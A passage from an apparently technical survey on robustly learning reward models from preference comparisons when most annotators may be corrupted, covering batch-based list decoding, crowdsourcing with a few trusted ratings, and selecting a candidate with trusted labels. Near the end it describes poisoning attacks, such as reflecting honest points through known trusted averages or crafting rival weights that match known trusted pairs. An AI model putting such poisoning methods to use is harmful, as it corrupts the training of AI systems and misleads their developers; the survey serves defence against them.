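An adversary can still add candidates to the list, but the list again holds only about 1/α candidates in total. Annotators who reverse every answer add a candidate near −θ, and those who answer at random add one near zero. The corrupted annotators can answer in any way here. The signed trust values of Hosseini and colleagues also relied on knowing who gave each comparison, but they required every annotator to follow, reverse or ignore the same reward.

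Batches also let the learner give each annotator equal weight. In the earlier example, each corrupted annotator supplied three times as many comparisons as an honest one. If the learner keeps the same number from each person, the honest share of the comparisons rises from a third to 60%. The gain disappears if one person controls many accounts, because the learner counts each account as a separate annotator.

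If the features vary more in some directions than in others, the average of yx tilts towards those directions, and the learner has to correct for it. A developer who chooses the pairs can measure this variation directly. If the features are far from Gaussian, the average may not point exactly along θ even after the correction.

Common ways of using annotators' identities assume that most annotators are honest. For example, *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinion on Reddit, had eight workers label each post, compared each worker's labels with the majority of the other seven, and removed workers who agreed less than 25% of the time. If most workers were adversarial, the same rule would remove the honest ones. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) tested models that estimate each annotator's ability, and randomized the labels of up to half the annotators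 in one dataset. The models' advantage over a majority vote grew with the number of corrupted annotators, but the test did not cover a corrupted majority.

### Batches in linear regression

The main theorems on batches with a corrupted majority concern linear regression with numerical answers, where σ is again the standard deviation of the noise. Das, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient List-Decodable Regression using Batches*, gave a polynomial-time algorithm that needs about 1/α answers from each annotator and about d/α² honest annotators, up to logarithmic factors. It returns at most 4/α² candidates, and the best is within

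O(σ log(2/α) / √(αn))

of θ. Without batches, the known algorithms needed an impossibly large dataset, and no algorithm could reduce the error much below σ/α. With batches, the error keeps falling as each annotator answers more questions.

The algorithm works with each record's gradient, which at weights w is (w·x − y)x and determines how far and in what direction the record would move w during training. Suppose w fits the whole dataset, so the gradients average to zero, but lies a distance D from θ. The honest gradients then have an average of length about D. As in the multi-filter for means, this gap from the overall average of zero adds about αD² to the variance of all the gradients in that direction.

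With single records, the learner can't detect this extra variance, because honest gradients have a variance of about D² + σ², which is larger than αD². Averaging each annotator's gradients reduces the honest variance to (D² + σ²)/n. Once n is well above 1/α, an excess of αD² is a clear sign of corruption, and the multi-filter can remove or split off batches. The process stops when D is about σ/√(αn), because the excess is then too small to detect.

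A few extreme records could still distort the gradients. Das and colleagues therefore cap the size of the prediction error w·x − y that each record can contribute. The cap reduces the number of honest batches their analysis needs from at least d² to about d. A suitable cap depends on how far w is from θ. The algorithm estimates this distance from the average prediction error in each batch, and splits the dataset further if those averages vary too much.

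Batches also remove the need for anti-concentration, so the theorem allows yes/no features coded as +1 and −1. In pooled data, an adversary could hide which of these features mattered by giving the opposite answer on half the records. If the same people give those opposite answers every time, they form a separate group, and the learner can list a candidate for each group.

For comparisons, the same calculation with logistic loss suggests an error of about 1/√(αn), in line with the direct average of yx, but the theorem covers only squared error on numerical answers. The learner also can't avoid this error by finding annotators whose answers are less noisy, as it could in regression, because an honest annotator's label stays random however good the candidate is.

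### Iterate and prune

The requirement of 1/α answers per annotator is hard to meet when few annotators are honest. *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (March 2025) reduced it to a constant times α^(−δ), for any fixed δ > 0. At α = 0.01 and δ = 1/2, for example, α^(−δ) is 10, while 1/α is 100. The paper also shortened the list to O(1/α) candidates, the best of which is within O(σα^(−δ/2)/√n) of θ.

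The algorithm improves a list of candidates over several rounds.

1. Start with a list that contains only the zero vector, and an upper limit R on the length of θ.
2. For each candidate w on the list, collect fresh batches and replace every answer y with y − w·x. The honest answers now follow the weights θ − w, which are what the candidate still lacks.
3. Average (y − w·x)x over each batch. With features scaled to have variance 1 in every direction, an honest average is an estimate of θ − w. Run a list-decoding algorithm for means on these averages, and add each of its O(1/α) answers to w to make new candidates.
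4. Combine the new candidates from every w, and prune the list back to O(1/α).
5. Repeat for about log(R/σ) rounds.

Repetition helps because the honest averages in step 3 have a spread proportional to (‖θ − w‖ + σ)/√n, where σ is the noise. If one candidate on the list is close to θ, one of its corrections at least halves the remaining error. The next round then estimates a shorter vector from less scattered points. The gains stop when the remaining error is comparable to the noise.

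An estimator that uses only the variance of the points has an error of about |θ − w|/√(αn) in each round, so it can't halve the remaining error unless n is well above 1/α. The 2025 algorithm also uses higher moments, through the sum-of-squares method. Honest averages rarely lie far out in any direction, so the algorithm can use these moments to detect groups of points that do. With moments up to order 2k, the factor 1/√α in the error falls to α^(−3/k).

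Without step 4, the list would grow by a factor of about 1/α in every round. At α = 0.2, ten rounds could produce 5¹⁰ candidates, or nearly ten million. To prune the list, the algorithm looks for a set of batches to support each candidate. The set must contain at least 0.9α of all batches, and the candidate must fit nearly all the batches in the set better than any distant candidate does. The algorithm drops candidates that have no such set and, from the rest, keeps only those that are far enough apart.

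Two distant candidates can't each fit the same batch better than the other, so their supporting sets barely overlap. This limits the final list to O(1/α) candidates. A candidate near θ stays on the list because it fits the honest batches better than any distant candidate does. The test compares only candidates that are far apart, since otherwise two almost identical good candidates could eliminate each other.

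The subtraction in step 2 doesn't work for comparisons, because subtracting a predicted reward gap from a yes/no label doesn't produce a label that follows θ − w. The pruning idea is easier to adapt. A developer could count the annotators whose comparisons a candidate predicts better than its distant rivals do. This count would measure the candidate's support, which single comparisons can't do, although the 2025 proof doesn't cover logistic loss.

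The algorithm needs batches of order α^(−6/k), so k must be at least 7 to improve on 1/α. But the proof requires roughly (4kd)^(8k)/α batches, which exceeds 10²⁰⁰ for k = 7 and 1,000 features. The paper also gives evidence that the complexity must be superpolynomial when n is much smaller than log(1/α). If n is well above d, one honest annotator's answers are enough to estimate θ, and the learner can fit each annotator separately. The algorithm of Das and colleagues works for n between 1/α and d, with more plausible requirements.

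### When honest annotators want different things

All these guarantees assume that honest annotators share one reward, so annotators who sincerely want something else count as corrupted.

Small differences between honest people put a floor under the error. Suppose each person's expected average of yx differs from the group's, with a standard deviation τ in every direction. The variance of the honest points is then 1/n + τ² instead of 1/n, and the error bound becomes

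√((1/n + τ²)/α).

With τ = 0.1 and α = 0.2, the bound never falls below 0.22, however many comparisons each person gives. More comparisons per annotator reduce random error but not real disagreement. *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020) allows for such disagreement by letting each honest source have its own distribution within a fixed distance of a common one, but it assumes that only a minority of sources are corrupted.

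If the differences are large, the list can contain a separate candidate for each group. *Linear Regression using Heterogeneous Data Batches* (Jain, Sen and colleagues, 2023) proves this for regression. Its algorithm returns about 1/α candidates, including an accurate one for every group that supplies more than a fraction α of the batches and follows a linear rule. There can be any number of groups, their rewards can be close together, and the features of the questions they answer can differ from group to group.

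In this setting, most annotators need to answer only two questions, provided that a few answer about 1/√α. The algorithm picks one of these few annotators' longer batches of answers and uses gradient descent to search for the weights that produced it. At each step, it uses the many short batches to find a small set of directions that preserves the gradients. It then looks for other long batches whose gradients are similar in those directions, and averages their gradients to get a better one for the next step. Running the search from somewhat more than 1/α randomly chosen long batches makes it likely that at least one comes from each large group.

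Annotators outside the large groups may give arbitrary answers, but each must draw them independently from some fixed distribution. The theorem therefore covers careless people and people with unusual preferences, but not adversaries who read the honest records before choosing their own. Das and colleagues allow such adversaries, but need longer batches and more data.

Whether a minority gets its own candidate on the list depends on the minimum α the developer sets. With a minimum of 10%, a group of 15% gets a candidate, while a group of 5% may get none. The developer can then use a few held-out answers from one annotator to find which candidate suits that person. Jain and colleagues proved that the number of answers needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. A developer could therefore use several reward models for different people. If the developer wants just one and all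 the trusted comparisons come from the majority group, the developer will choose the majority's reward over the minority's.

Disagreement of this kind is common in preference data. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites evidence from PRISM, whose 1,500 participants came from 75 countries, that preferences about AI responses depend on the person and the context. Telling disagreement from error takes several answers per person, because a different standard shows up again in the same person's other answers, whereas a misreading usually does not. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which studied a hate-speech dataset with three annotators per post, could not tell whether a two-to-one split came from different standards or from someone misreading the post.

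*Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) applies this idea to reward learning. It looks for groups of users whose comparisons consistently differ from the majority's and tries to separate them from users who are merely noisy. However, it aims to learn a single reward for the whole crowd, and it assumes that at least 51% of users share an understanding of what the AI should do.

### A few ratings by the person in charge

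A developer who judges a few items personally can use the crowd to judge the rest. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, considered a manager who wants to find the best fraction β of a large collection, such as the best tenth of a set of written answers. Each rater scores a random selection of items from 0 to 1. A fraction α of raters are reliable, and the others may collude and may know how the reliable raters behave.

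The basic idea is that reliable raters agree with one another, so they form a large cluster. At most 1/α clusters can be that large, and the manager could check each one against a few of their own ratings. But when each rater scores only a few items out of thousands, two raters usually have no items in common, so the algorithm can't compare them directly.

Steinhardt and colleagues get around this with a matrix that has one row per rater and one column per item. An entry near 1 means the rater would place the item in the best fraction β of items, whether or not the rater has seen it. In the ideal matrix, all reliable raters have the same row, so their part of the matrix has rank 1, which means every row is a multiple of a single row.

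The low-rank step fills in the whole matrix to match the observed ratings as closely as possible, subject to two limits. First, each rater's row may select at most a fraction β of the items. This stops a spammer from gaining influence by giving top ratings to half the collection when honest raters give them to only a tenth. Second, the matrix must have a small nuclear norm, a quantity that favors matrices built from few patterns and is much easier to optimize than rank. Raters therefore have to share patterns, so one reliable person's ratings help fill the gaps in another's row.

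Adversaries can affect the reliable rows only by using up the limit on the nuclear norm, which all rows share. This limit must be at least 1/α times what the reliable raters need, because adversaries can create about 1/α groups that look just like the reliable raters. Steinhardt and colleagues set the limit at 2/ε times this minimum, where ε is the allowed loss of quality, and proved that the adversaries then have only a small effect on the reliable rows.

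In the selection step, the manager rates some random items, and the algorithm scores each row by how highly the manager rated the items that row selects. The algorithm then averages the best αn of the n rows and uses a random procedure to convert the average into a definite set of items. It repeats the conversion until the set also does well on a second sample of the manager's ratings.

With 99% probability, the chosen items have an average quality at most ε below that of the true best fraction. The two costs are

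- Õ(1/(βα³ε⁴)) ratings from each rater, when there are as many raters as items
- Õ(1/(βε²)) ratings from the manager.

The number of ratings needed from each rater and from the manager doesn't grow with the size of the collection. Halving ε multiplies each rater's number by 16 and the manager's by 4. The manager's number is close to the minimum possible when α is at most β, but Steinhardt and colleagues expect that raters could do much less. When α is below one half, the manager has to rate some items, because an adversary could create raters who behave exactly like the reliable ones but with the items shuffled.

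When the manager considers one item substantially better than another, reliable raters only need to give the better item a higher score on average. Their scores don't have to match the manager's, so strict and lenient raters can both be reliable. This is a weaker form of the shared-reward assumption, but it still excludes a group that sincerely ranks the items in a different order.

The method handles comparisons if each item is an ordered pair of responses and the rating is 1 when the rater prefers the first response. Including every pair in both orders makes β one half, and the selected items then serve as preference labels, which a developer could use to train an ordinary reward model. But the guarantee applies to the average over all pairs, so the labels could still be wrong on one small topic.

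### How small can the honest fraction be?

The answer depends on how many questions each person answers. Meister and Valiant (2018), in *A Data Prism*, considered n yes/no questions, of which each evaluator answers a random r. For preference data, each question could be which response in a pair is better. Honest evaluators get each answer wrong independently with probability p, and the learner knows the correct answers to a small random sample of the questions. Nearly all the other answers can then be recovered if

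α > 1/(2 − 2p)^r.

If honest evaluators answer ten questions each and never err, α only has to exceed 1/1,024. If p = 0.25, as on the running example pair, α has to exceed about 1/58.

Any set of r questions has 2^r possible combinations of answers. A random evaluator gives the correct combination with probability at least α(1 − p)^r, whatever the adversaries do. Above the threshold, this probability is more than 1/2^r, so the learner can rule out every combination that a fraction 1/2^r or less of evaluators gave, without ruling out the correct one. Since the fractions add up to 1, they can't all exceed 1/2^r, so the learner can rule out at least one combination for every set of r questions.

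At the threshold, the adversaries can make all the combinations equally common, so the dataset contains no information. With r = 1 and p = 0, the threshold is one half, which is the limit for pooled comparisons. Recording which answers came from the same person moves the threshold away from that limit.

Applying this to every set of r questions leaves only a limited number of substantially different answer keys. For example, if r = 2 and every pair of questions allows only "both yes" or "both no", then the answers are either all yes or all no, and one trusted answer shows which. In general, the number of trusted answers needed depends on r and on the share ε of mistakes the learner can accept, but not on n. Meister and Valiant proved that about r/ε trusted answers are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors, if computing time is unlimited. Their fast algorithm needs about 4^r/ε.

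The drawback is the number of evaluators. An early version of the work required about n^r, so that enough people would answer every possible set of r questions. The published version reduced this to

Õ(n^(log(1/α)/log(2 − 2p))).

At α = 0.2 and p = 0.25, the exponent is just under 4, which for 1,000 pairs comes to about 800 billion evaluators, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A number of evaluators nearly linear in the number of pairs is enough against a weaker adversary, whose answers to each set of questions don't depend on which evaluations the developer has collected.

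The method also treats the questions as unrelated, so it recovers answers for a fixed set of pairs and does not by itself predict preferences on new ones. A linear reward model uses the same θ for every pair, which lets the regression methods work with far fewer people.

Meister and Valiant's main example is a sincere minority, the students among a company's customers. The company has customers' ratings of its products but no record of which customers were students. It can hire a few students to rate a small random sample of products, then use their answers to extract students' preferences on nearly all the products from the old ratings. Here α is the students' share of the customers. The company could extract another group's preferences from the same untrusted data if the trusted answers came from that group instead.

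### A trusted oracle and a mostly adversarial crowd

A developer who can still put questions to the crowd can also use each trusted answer to dismiss annotators who disagree with it. In *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd*, Awasthi, Blum and colleagues (2017) showed that if a fraction α of workers always label correctly, at most 2/α expert answers are enough to learn any classifier that is efficiently learnable from clean labels. When α is about 0.4, one expert answer is enough.

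Zeng and Shen extended this to honest workers who make mistakes, each with probability at most η on any item. Their algorithm asks a random sample of workers about each item. On average, at most a fraction 1 − (1 − η)α of the workers answer wrongly, either as adversaries or by honest mistake. A larger majority must therefore be right, and the algorithm accepts its answer. If the majority is smaller, the algorithm asks a trusted oracle, which always answers correctly, then dismisses every worker who gave a different answer and starts again with the rest.

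Suppose α = 0.2 and honest workers never err. The algorithm uses a stricter threshold to allow for sampling error, and accepts a vote only if at least 95% of workers agree. If all the adversaries give the wrong answer, the vote is 80 to 20, the oracle's answer contradicts the majority, and the algorithm removes every adversary. If only a tenth of the workers give the wrong answer, the majority is right but too small to be accepted, and the algorithm removes that tenth. An adversary who answers wrongly can therefore stay in the pool only if the correct answer gets at least 95% of the vote.

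When honest workers also make mistakes, checking workers against each trusted answer removes some of the honest ones too. The honest share of the pool rises only if the check removes a larger fraction of the adversaries than of the honest workers, so the proof requires η < α/16. When honest mistakes are very rare, the method needs about 1/α trusted answers, and this number doesn't grow with the dataset.

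With the votes now reliable, the algorithm trains three classifiers and combines them by majority vote. It trains the second on a mixture of items that the first gets right and items that it gets wrong, and the third on items where the first two disagree. This keeps the average number of workers per item constant, whereas checking every label by an ordinary vote would take more workers per item as the dataset grew. Because the adversaries control only the labels, the guarantee holds for any distribution of items, unlike the regression results.

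Zeng and Shen also showed how comparisons can replace most labels. In their setting, workers either label an item as positive or negative, for instance a response as acceptable or not, or choose which of two items is more likely to be positive. The algorithm uses the comparisons to sort the items, then uses binary search to find where the labels change from negative to positive. Sorting 1,000 responses takes around 10,000 comparisons, after which about ten labels are enough to classify them all. Several workers answer each question.

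The total number of labels the algorithm requests from the crowd falls from Õ(d/ε) to Õ(log(d/ε)), where d measures the complexity of the classifier and ε is its allowed error rate. The total number of questions doesn't fall, though, so the method helps only if comparisons are cheaper or easier to answer. A fraction of the workers who compare items must also be honest, and the same pruning protects the sorting, using its own trusted answers.

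The limit on honest mistakes makes this result hard to apply to preferences. At α = 0.2, honest workers must err less than 1.25% of the time on every item, but on the running example pair they choose the worse response 25% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an error rate below 1.25% requires a reward gap of at least 4.4. Sorting makes the problem worse because it has to compare neighbouring responses, whose rewards may be almost equal. When they are, honest annotators choose the better response only slightly more than half the time.

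## Choosing from the list with a few trusted comparisons

In semi-verified learning, the developer has the large untrusted dataset and k trusted points, which must come from the same distribution as the honest data. Charikar and colleagues observed that anyone who can produce a short list can also learn from a few trusted points, and vice versa, but the two conversions differ greatly in efficiency.

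### Trading trusted points for list length

To get from a list to a single answer, the developer scores all m candidates on the same k trusted points and keeps the best. A wrong candidate can outscore the right one only by luck. The chance of that falls like e^(−ck), where c depends on how clearly the points separate the two candidates. The chance that any of the m − 1 wrong candidates gets lucky is therefore at most (m − 1)e^(−ck). To keep it below δ, the developer needs

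k = log((m − 1)/δ) / c

trusted points. Doubling the length of the list adds only about log 2 / c more.

The opposite conversion, from a method that learns from k trusted points to one that produces a list without any, takes many repetitions. The developer can draw k untrusted points at random, run the method as if they were trusted, and repeat with new draws. All k points are uncorrupted with probability of about α^k, so roughly (1/α)^k repetitions give a list with a good candidate on it. At α = 0.2, that is 3,125 candidates for k = 5 and nearly ten million for k = 10.

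This conversion also shows that a few trusted comparisons aren't enough to make pooled data usable in the worst case. At α = 1/2, a method that needed k trusted comparisons would produce a list of about 2^k candidates. With 1,000 features, the list must have at least about 10^300 candidates, so k must be close to 1,000, or about one trusted comparison per feature. A few comparisons are enough only when a short list exists, such as one built from batches.

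For some losses, Charikar and colleagues need just one trusted point and no list. Their algorithm narrows the possible weights to a small ellipse. Suppose the loss has the form φ(w·x), where φ never changes faster than its argument. Within the ellipse, w·x differs between honest points by only about r/√α, compared with about r√d without the ellipse, where r is the maximum length of w and d is the number of features. With r = 1, α = 0.2 and d = 1,000, these differences are 2.2 and 32. For weights in the ellipse, the loss on a single trusted point is therefore close to the average honest loss, so the developer can pick the weights with the lowest loss on that point.

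The logistic loss has this form, with yx in place of x. But an error of 2.2 is vacuous for this loss, as it was for pooled comparisons, so the developer still needs a list.

### Contests between candidates

A simple way to choose from a list is to compare two candidates at a time.

1. Take two candidates and find pairs of responses that they rank differently. This step needs no labels, because the developer can compute both rankings.
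2. Collect trusted labels for n of these pairs.
3. Keep the candidate that agrees with more of the labels.
4. Compare it with the next candidate on the list, using new pairs, and continue to the end.

Suppose one candidate ranks every pair correctly and each trusted label is independently right with probability p. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, limits the chance that the correct candidate fails to win a contest to

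exp(−2n(p − ½)²).

With five candidates, the correct one is in at most four contests. To keep the total chance of failure below 5%, each contest may fail with probability 1.25%. If trusted labels are right 75% of the time, n must be at least log(80) / (2 × 0.25²) ≈ 35.1, so each contest needs 36 labels, and all the contests together need at most 144. At 90% accuracy, 14 labels per contest are enough.

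Hoeffding's inequality overestimates how many labels each contest needs. An exact binomial calculation gives 17 labels at 75% accuracy and 5 at 90%. The developer can also stop a contest as soon as one candidate is four labels ahead. At 75% accuracy, the correct candidate then loses a contest with probability 1/(1 + 3⁴), or about 1.2%, and its contests last about eight labels on average.

These numbers depend on choosing pairs that the candidates rank differently. If the developer draws pairs at random and two candidates disagree on 5% of them, it takes about 720 labels to get 36 that distinguish between the two. The same random labels can serve every contest, though, so about 720 are enough for all four, provided the correct candidate disagrees with each rival on at least 5% of pairs.

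### When no candidate is exactly right

List-decoding theorems guarantee only that some candidate is close to the truth, so even the best candidate may make mistakes, and the contests then work less well. Suppose the best candidate misranks 9% of pairs, a rival misranks 10%, and they never misrank the same pair. They disagree on 19% of pairs, and the best candidate is right on only 10/19 of those. Labels with 75% accuracy then agree with it on 51.3% of the disputed pairs, and using Hoeffding's inequality to guarantee with high probability that it wins would require more than 12,000 labels. Choosing the rival would lower accuracy by only one percentage point, so the developer shouldn't insist on finding the best candidate.

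Statisticians call the more modest goal hypothesis selection. Each candidate predicts a probability that A beats B, and the candidate's distance from the truth is the average gap between its predicted probabilities and the true ones. (This is the total variation distance between the two distributions of labelled pairs.) Let OPT be the distance of the best candidate on the list. Zou (2026), in *Hypothesis Selection via Weighted Medians*, gives the standard guarantee, which in the notation used here is

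distance of the chosen candidate ≤ 3 · OPT + ε, with probability 1 − δ,

from O(log(m/δ)/ε²) trusted comparisons drawn at random. Zou's contribution is speed, since the running time grows only slightly faster than the length of the list. The guarantee itself is decades old.

The factor of 3 comes from the analysis of the classical method. For any two candidates, take the set of labelled pairs to which the first assigns a higher probability than the second does. Their predictions for the share of data in this set differ by the distance between the two candidates. The developer measures the actual share of trusted comparisons in each such set, then picks the candidate whose largest prediction error is smallest. The best candidate's predictions are off by at most OPT plus the sampling error, so the chosen candidate's are too. The chosen candidate is therefore within 2 · OPT plus twice the sampling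 error of the best one. Since the best candidate is at distance OPT from the truth, the chosen one is within 3 · OPT plus twice the sampling error of the truth.

With five candidates there are ten such sets. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1,200 trusted comparisons are enough to keep the chance of failure at or below 5% when ε = 0.1, and about 4,800 when ε = 0.05. The bound is useful only when OPT is small too. If honest annotators pick the better response 75% of the time on every pair, a model that predicts a tie on every pair is at distance 0.25. With OPT = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the bound guarantees only the same 0.25.

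The step-by-step contests above are riskier here. *Learning Poisson Binomial Distributions* (2011) describes a two-candidate test that uses 2 log(1/δ)/ε² samples and guarantees a winner close to the truth if either candidate is close. But the winner can be somewhat worse than the loser, and this error can build up over a series of contests. *Data Structures for Density Estimation* (2023) describes a tournament that avoids this by testing every candidate against every other and choosing the one with the most wins, which guarantees an approximation factor of 9.

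No method that must return a candidate from the list can guarantee a factor below 3 in general. *Statistically Optimal and Near Linear Time Hypothesis Selection* (Kale, Shaeiri and Talwar, 2026) achieves a factor of 2, the best possible, by building a new distribution from the candidates. For preference data, this would produce a probability for each pair of responses, but those probabilities might not come from a single score for each response, so the developer might not get a usable reward model.

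Kale and colleagues also show that the number of samples can't be much smaller, even when one candidate is exactly right. Translated to comparisons, their proof uses candidates that favour one response in each pair with a probability of only ½ + 6ε, so every label is close to a coin flip. The 36-label contest needs far fewer labels because it assumes 75% accuracy and lets the developer choose the pairs.

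A developer who cares only about rankings can avoid the factor of 3 by choosing the candidate that agrees with the most trusted labels. Pairs that all candidates rank the same way can't affect this choice. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, tested the same principle on classifiers in 108 comparisons across nine datasets. Labels on the items where classifiers disagreed were enough to settle every choice based on accuracy. Choices that also depended on which predictions a classifier was most confident about always needed labels on other items too, and took labels for at least 56–57% of items on average. Similarly, two reward models can rank every pair identically but differ in the size of their reward gaps, so disagreement pairs can't distinguish them.

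### Choosing which pairs to label

One label can count against several candidates at once. Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, analyses a method that repeatedly chooses the question on which the remaining candidates split most evenly, then drops those whose predictions were wrong. Under certain conditions, it finds the right one of N candidates using a number of questions proportional to log N. When answers are noisy, the simplest remedy is to repeat each question and take a majority vote. Since a person may make the same mistake twice, the developer should use different pairs that split the candidates in the same way.

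The table compares the three approaches using Hoeffding's inequality, with 75% label accuracy and a 5% chance of failure. It assumes that one candidate is exactly right and disagrees with each of the others on at least 5% of pairs.

| How the developer chooses pairs | Labels for 5 candidates | Labels for 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Separate contests on disagreement pairs | 144 | 6,039 |
| One random sample for all contests | 720 | 1,220 |
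| Pairs that split the remaining candidates evenly | 99 | 280 |

Even splits don't always exist. If each wrong candidate differs from the true reward on a different topic, every disagreement pair isolates a single candidate, and the method has to remove them one by one. A wrong majority vote also removes the right candidate permanently. Nowak therefore recommends keeping every candidate and multiplying its weight by 1 − β when it predicts a label correctly and by β when it doesn't, for some β below one half. The right candidate can then recover from a run of bad labels.

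A label is also more informative when the candidates disagree by a wide margin. It is useful if one candidate gives A a 75% chance and another gives it 25%, but provides almost no information if they give 52% and 48%. Averaging the two reward models produces a tie in both cases, so the developer has to look at them separately. *AERO* (2026) does this by having each reward model in an ensemble vote for the best response to a prompt. It uses the spread of the votes to decide which prompts to send to a trusted labeller on a fixed budget. Votes don't record margins, however, so an evenly divided vote may reflect near-ties in the models' scores. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which chooses response pairs for labelling, adds that finding the best response is a different task from finding the most informative pair.

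Experiments show that choosing among existing models can take far fewer labels than earlier methods needed. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) cut the labelling needed to find the best model by upwards of 70% compared with the best earlier method, using 26 benchmark tasks. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025) reduced labelling by 14.9% to 81.8% compared with the strongest alternative, across 23 datasets. Neither study tested candidates shaped by an adversary.

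Results with human preference labels are less consistent. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) mostly used synthetic labels that always favoured the higher-reward option, and active selection often helped with these labels. With crowdsourced human labels, none of the methods did better with active selection than with random pairs.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) had more success on HH-RLHF, where its method was more accurate than five alternatives. The method concentrates on pairs whose preferred response is still uncertain and stops collecting labels for those it has settled. In an example with d independent weights, all equal to 1 except for one small weight ε, it needs about d + 1/ε² labels, compared with d/ε² for a standard design. With 1,000 features and ε = 0.1, that is about 1,100 labels instead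 of 100,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. But because the method learns the reward from scratch, the number of labels it needs still grows with the number of features, which isn't true of choosing from a list.

### Sources of trusted labels

Expert comparisons are the most flexible source, because an expert can judge whichever pairs the candidates disagree on. A more careful expert can be worth the extra money, since raising accuracy from 75% to 90% cuts the labels needed per contest from 36 to 14.

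Tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems or programs with tests, can provide labels that are almost never wrong. If the labels are never wrong, each one on a disagreement pair eliminates at least one candidate, so four are enough to choose among five candidates. However, these tasks may not distinguish candidates that differ on qualities the tasks don't cover. For example, two candidates that differ in how much they value politeness may rank every pair of mathematical answers identically.

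If the developer knows that one annotator in the dataset is honest, they can trust all of that person's comparisons without collecting new labels. But nobody chose those pairs to separate the candidates. If two candidates disagree on 5% of pairs, only about five of 100 comparisons will help choose between them. To get 36 useful labels from those 100, the candidates would have to disagree on 36% of pairs. The developer also ends up with the candidate that best fits this one person, who may have unusual preferences.

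Absolute ratings, like those the manager gave in the crowdsourcing method, each contribute to several comparisons. Ten ratings of responses to the same prompt imply 45 comparisons, but these aren't independent, because one mistaken rating affects nine of them. Ratings also indicate how much better one response is than another, which can distinguish between candidates that rank everything the same way. To use this information, the developer has to allow for how generous the rater is and how much of the scale they use.

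Any of these sources can settle a pure sign ambiguity. For instance, Hosseini and colleagues' trust values narrow the candidates to a reward R and its reverse, −R. These disagree on every pair that isn't tied, so one reliable label is enough to choose between them. The pair needs to have an obvious winner, because an honest annotator rarely errs on such pairs.

### Using trusted data inside the estimator

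Another option is to skip the list and use trusted data only where the untrusted data is ambiguous. *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (Zhao and Wan, 2023) does this for training spread over many machines, most of which an attacker may control. Each machine sends the server a gradient, and the server has to estimate the average of the honest machines' gradients.

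The algorithm finds the p directions in which the gradients vary most and randomly removes points that lie far out along them. It repeats this until fewer than p directions have large variance. As in the multi-filter, small variance in the remaining directions means the average of the surviving points is close to the honest average there. The final estimate uses the average of the surviving points in the remaining directions and the average of the clean data in the p suspicious ones.

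The proof requires p to be above 8/α, which is 40 directions at α = 0.2, regardless of the number of features. When the attacker can only add points, the error is of order σ/√α even with a single clean point, whereas choosing from a list of means takes about log(1/α) clean points. With several clean points, the direct method also works without a precise value for α. But a clean point is a whole vector, so the result doesn't mean that a single trusted comparison is enough.

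Zhao and Wan proved that no method can improve on this order of error when clean points are very scarce, but the constants in their guarantee are large. At α = 0.2, it allows an error of about 35σ, while averaging 50 clean points in 1,000 dimensions, with no untrusted data, gives an error of about 4.5σ. The guaranteed error is smaller than the clean average's error only when there are more than about 1,200 dimensions per clean point.

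The experiments are more encouraging. Zhao and Wan simulated a linear regression with 500 machines, 350 of them attacked, and 50 clean samples. With 25 features, their method did about as well as earlier ones that also used clean data. With 100 or more, their method still worked, while the earlier ones failed to converge properly. But the attacked machines sent random noise, which is much easier to handle than gradients that consistently point to a particular wrong answer.

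For preference data, each annotator could take the place of a machine, with a gradient averaged over n comparisons. The bound on the final weights is then of order

(σ/√α) × (1/√N + 1/√n),

where N is the number of trusted comparisons and σ measures the spread of the gradients from single comparisons. The theorem requires a loss that curves upwards in every direction. Logistic loss does so if the weights are bounded and the features vary in every direction, so this result appears to cover comparisons, unlike the batch theorems for regression. It needs about d/α annotators, or 5,000 with 1,000 features and α = 0.2.

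### How selection can go wrong

Choosing between two candidates takes many more trusted labels when the pairs they disagree on are near-ties. If the reward gap on those pairs is only 0.2, honest labels are right 55% of the time and each contest takes 877 labels instead of 36. Nearly identical candidates can also require many labels. Meister and Valiant give an example in which the possible answer keys differ on only a few of n questions, and finding the exact one takes a number of trusted answers proportional to n. The developer can avoid both problems by skipping pairs with a small predicted gap and merging candidates that rarely disagree.

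Biased raters are more dangerous, because extra labels make the wrong choice more certain. Charikar and colleagues' definition rules them out by requiring trusted points to come from the honest distribution. Choosing disagreement pairs can also magnify a bias. Suppose trusted raters are right on 95% of all pairs but wrong on the other 5% because they overvalue politeness. If two candidates differ only on that 5%, every label in their contest is wrong. A rater's overall accuracy in an audit is therefore a poor guide to their accuracy in a particular contest. The developer should check accuracy on the disagreement pairs, ideally with raters who don't share the bias.

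The trusted data must also stay secret while the untrusted data is collected. Zhao and Wan show why with an attack on mean estimation. An adversary who knows the trusted points computes their average and reflects half of the honest points through it. The dataset then contains two mirror-image groups at the same distance from the trusted average, so the trusted data can't show which group is honest.

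An adversary can similarly exploit comparisons if it knows in advance which pairs the developer will use. With 1,000 features and 144 known pairs, it can construct rival weights that give the true reward gap on all 144 pairs but differ from the true weights in the other 856 directions. Records that follow the rival weights can put them on the list as a candidate, and no trusted label will count against them. Choosing the pairs after the list is complete prevents this, because the developer can then ask about pairs on which the rival and the true candidate disagree.

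Selection will return a candidate even if the list contains no good one, which can happen when the developer sets the minimum α too high. The developer can check the selected candidate against a separate random sample of trusted comparisons. If it agrees with only about half of those labels while two trusted raters usually agree with each other, the developer should reject the whole list.

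## What has been tried with neural reward models

Most guarantees so far apply to linear rewards with fixed features. Researchers have used small trusted datasets to guide neural reward models, but usually with much less corruption in the data than the theory allows.

### Reweighting the heads of one network

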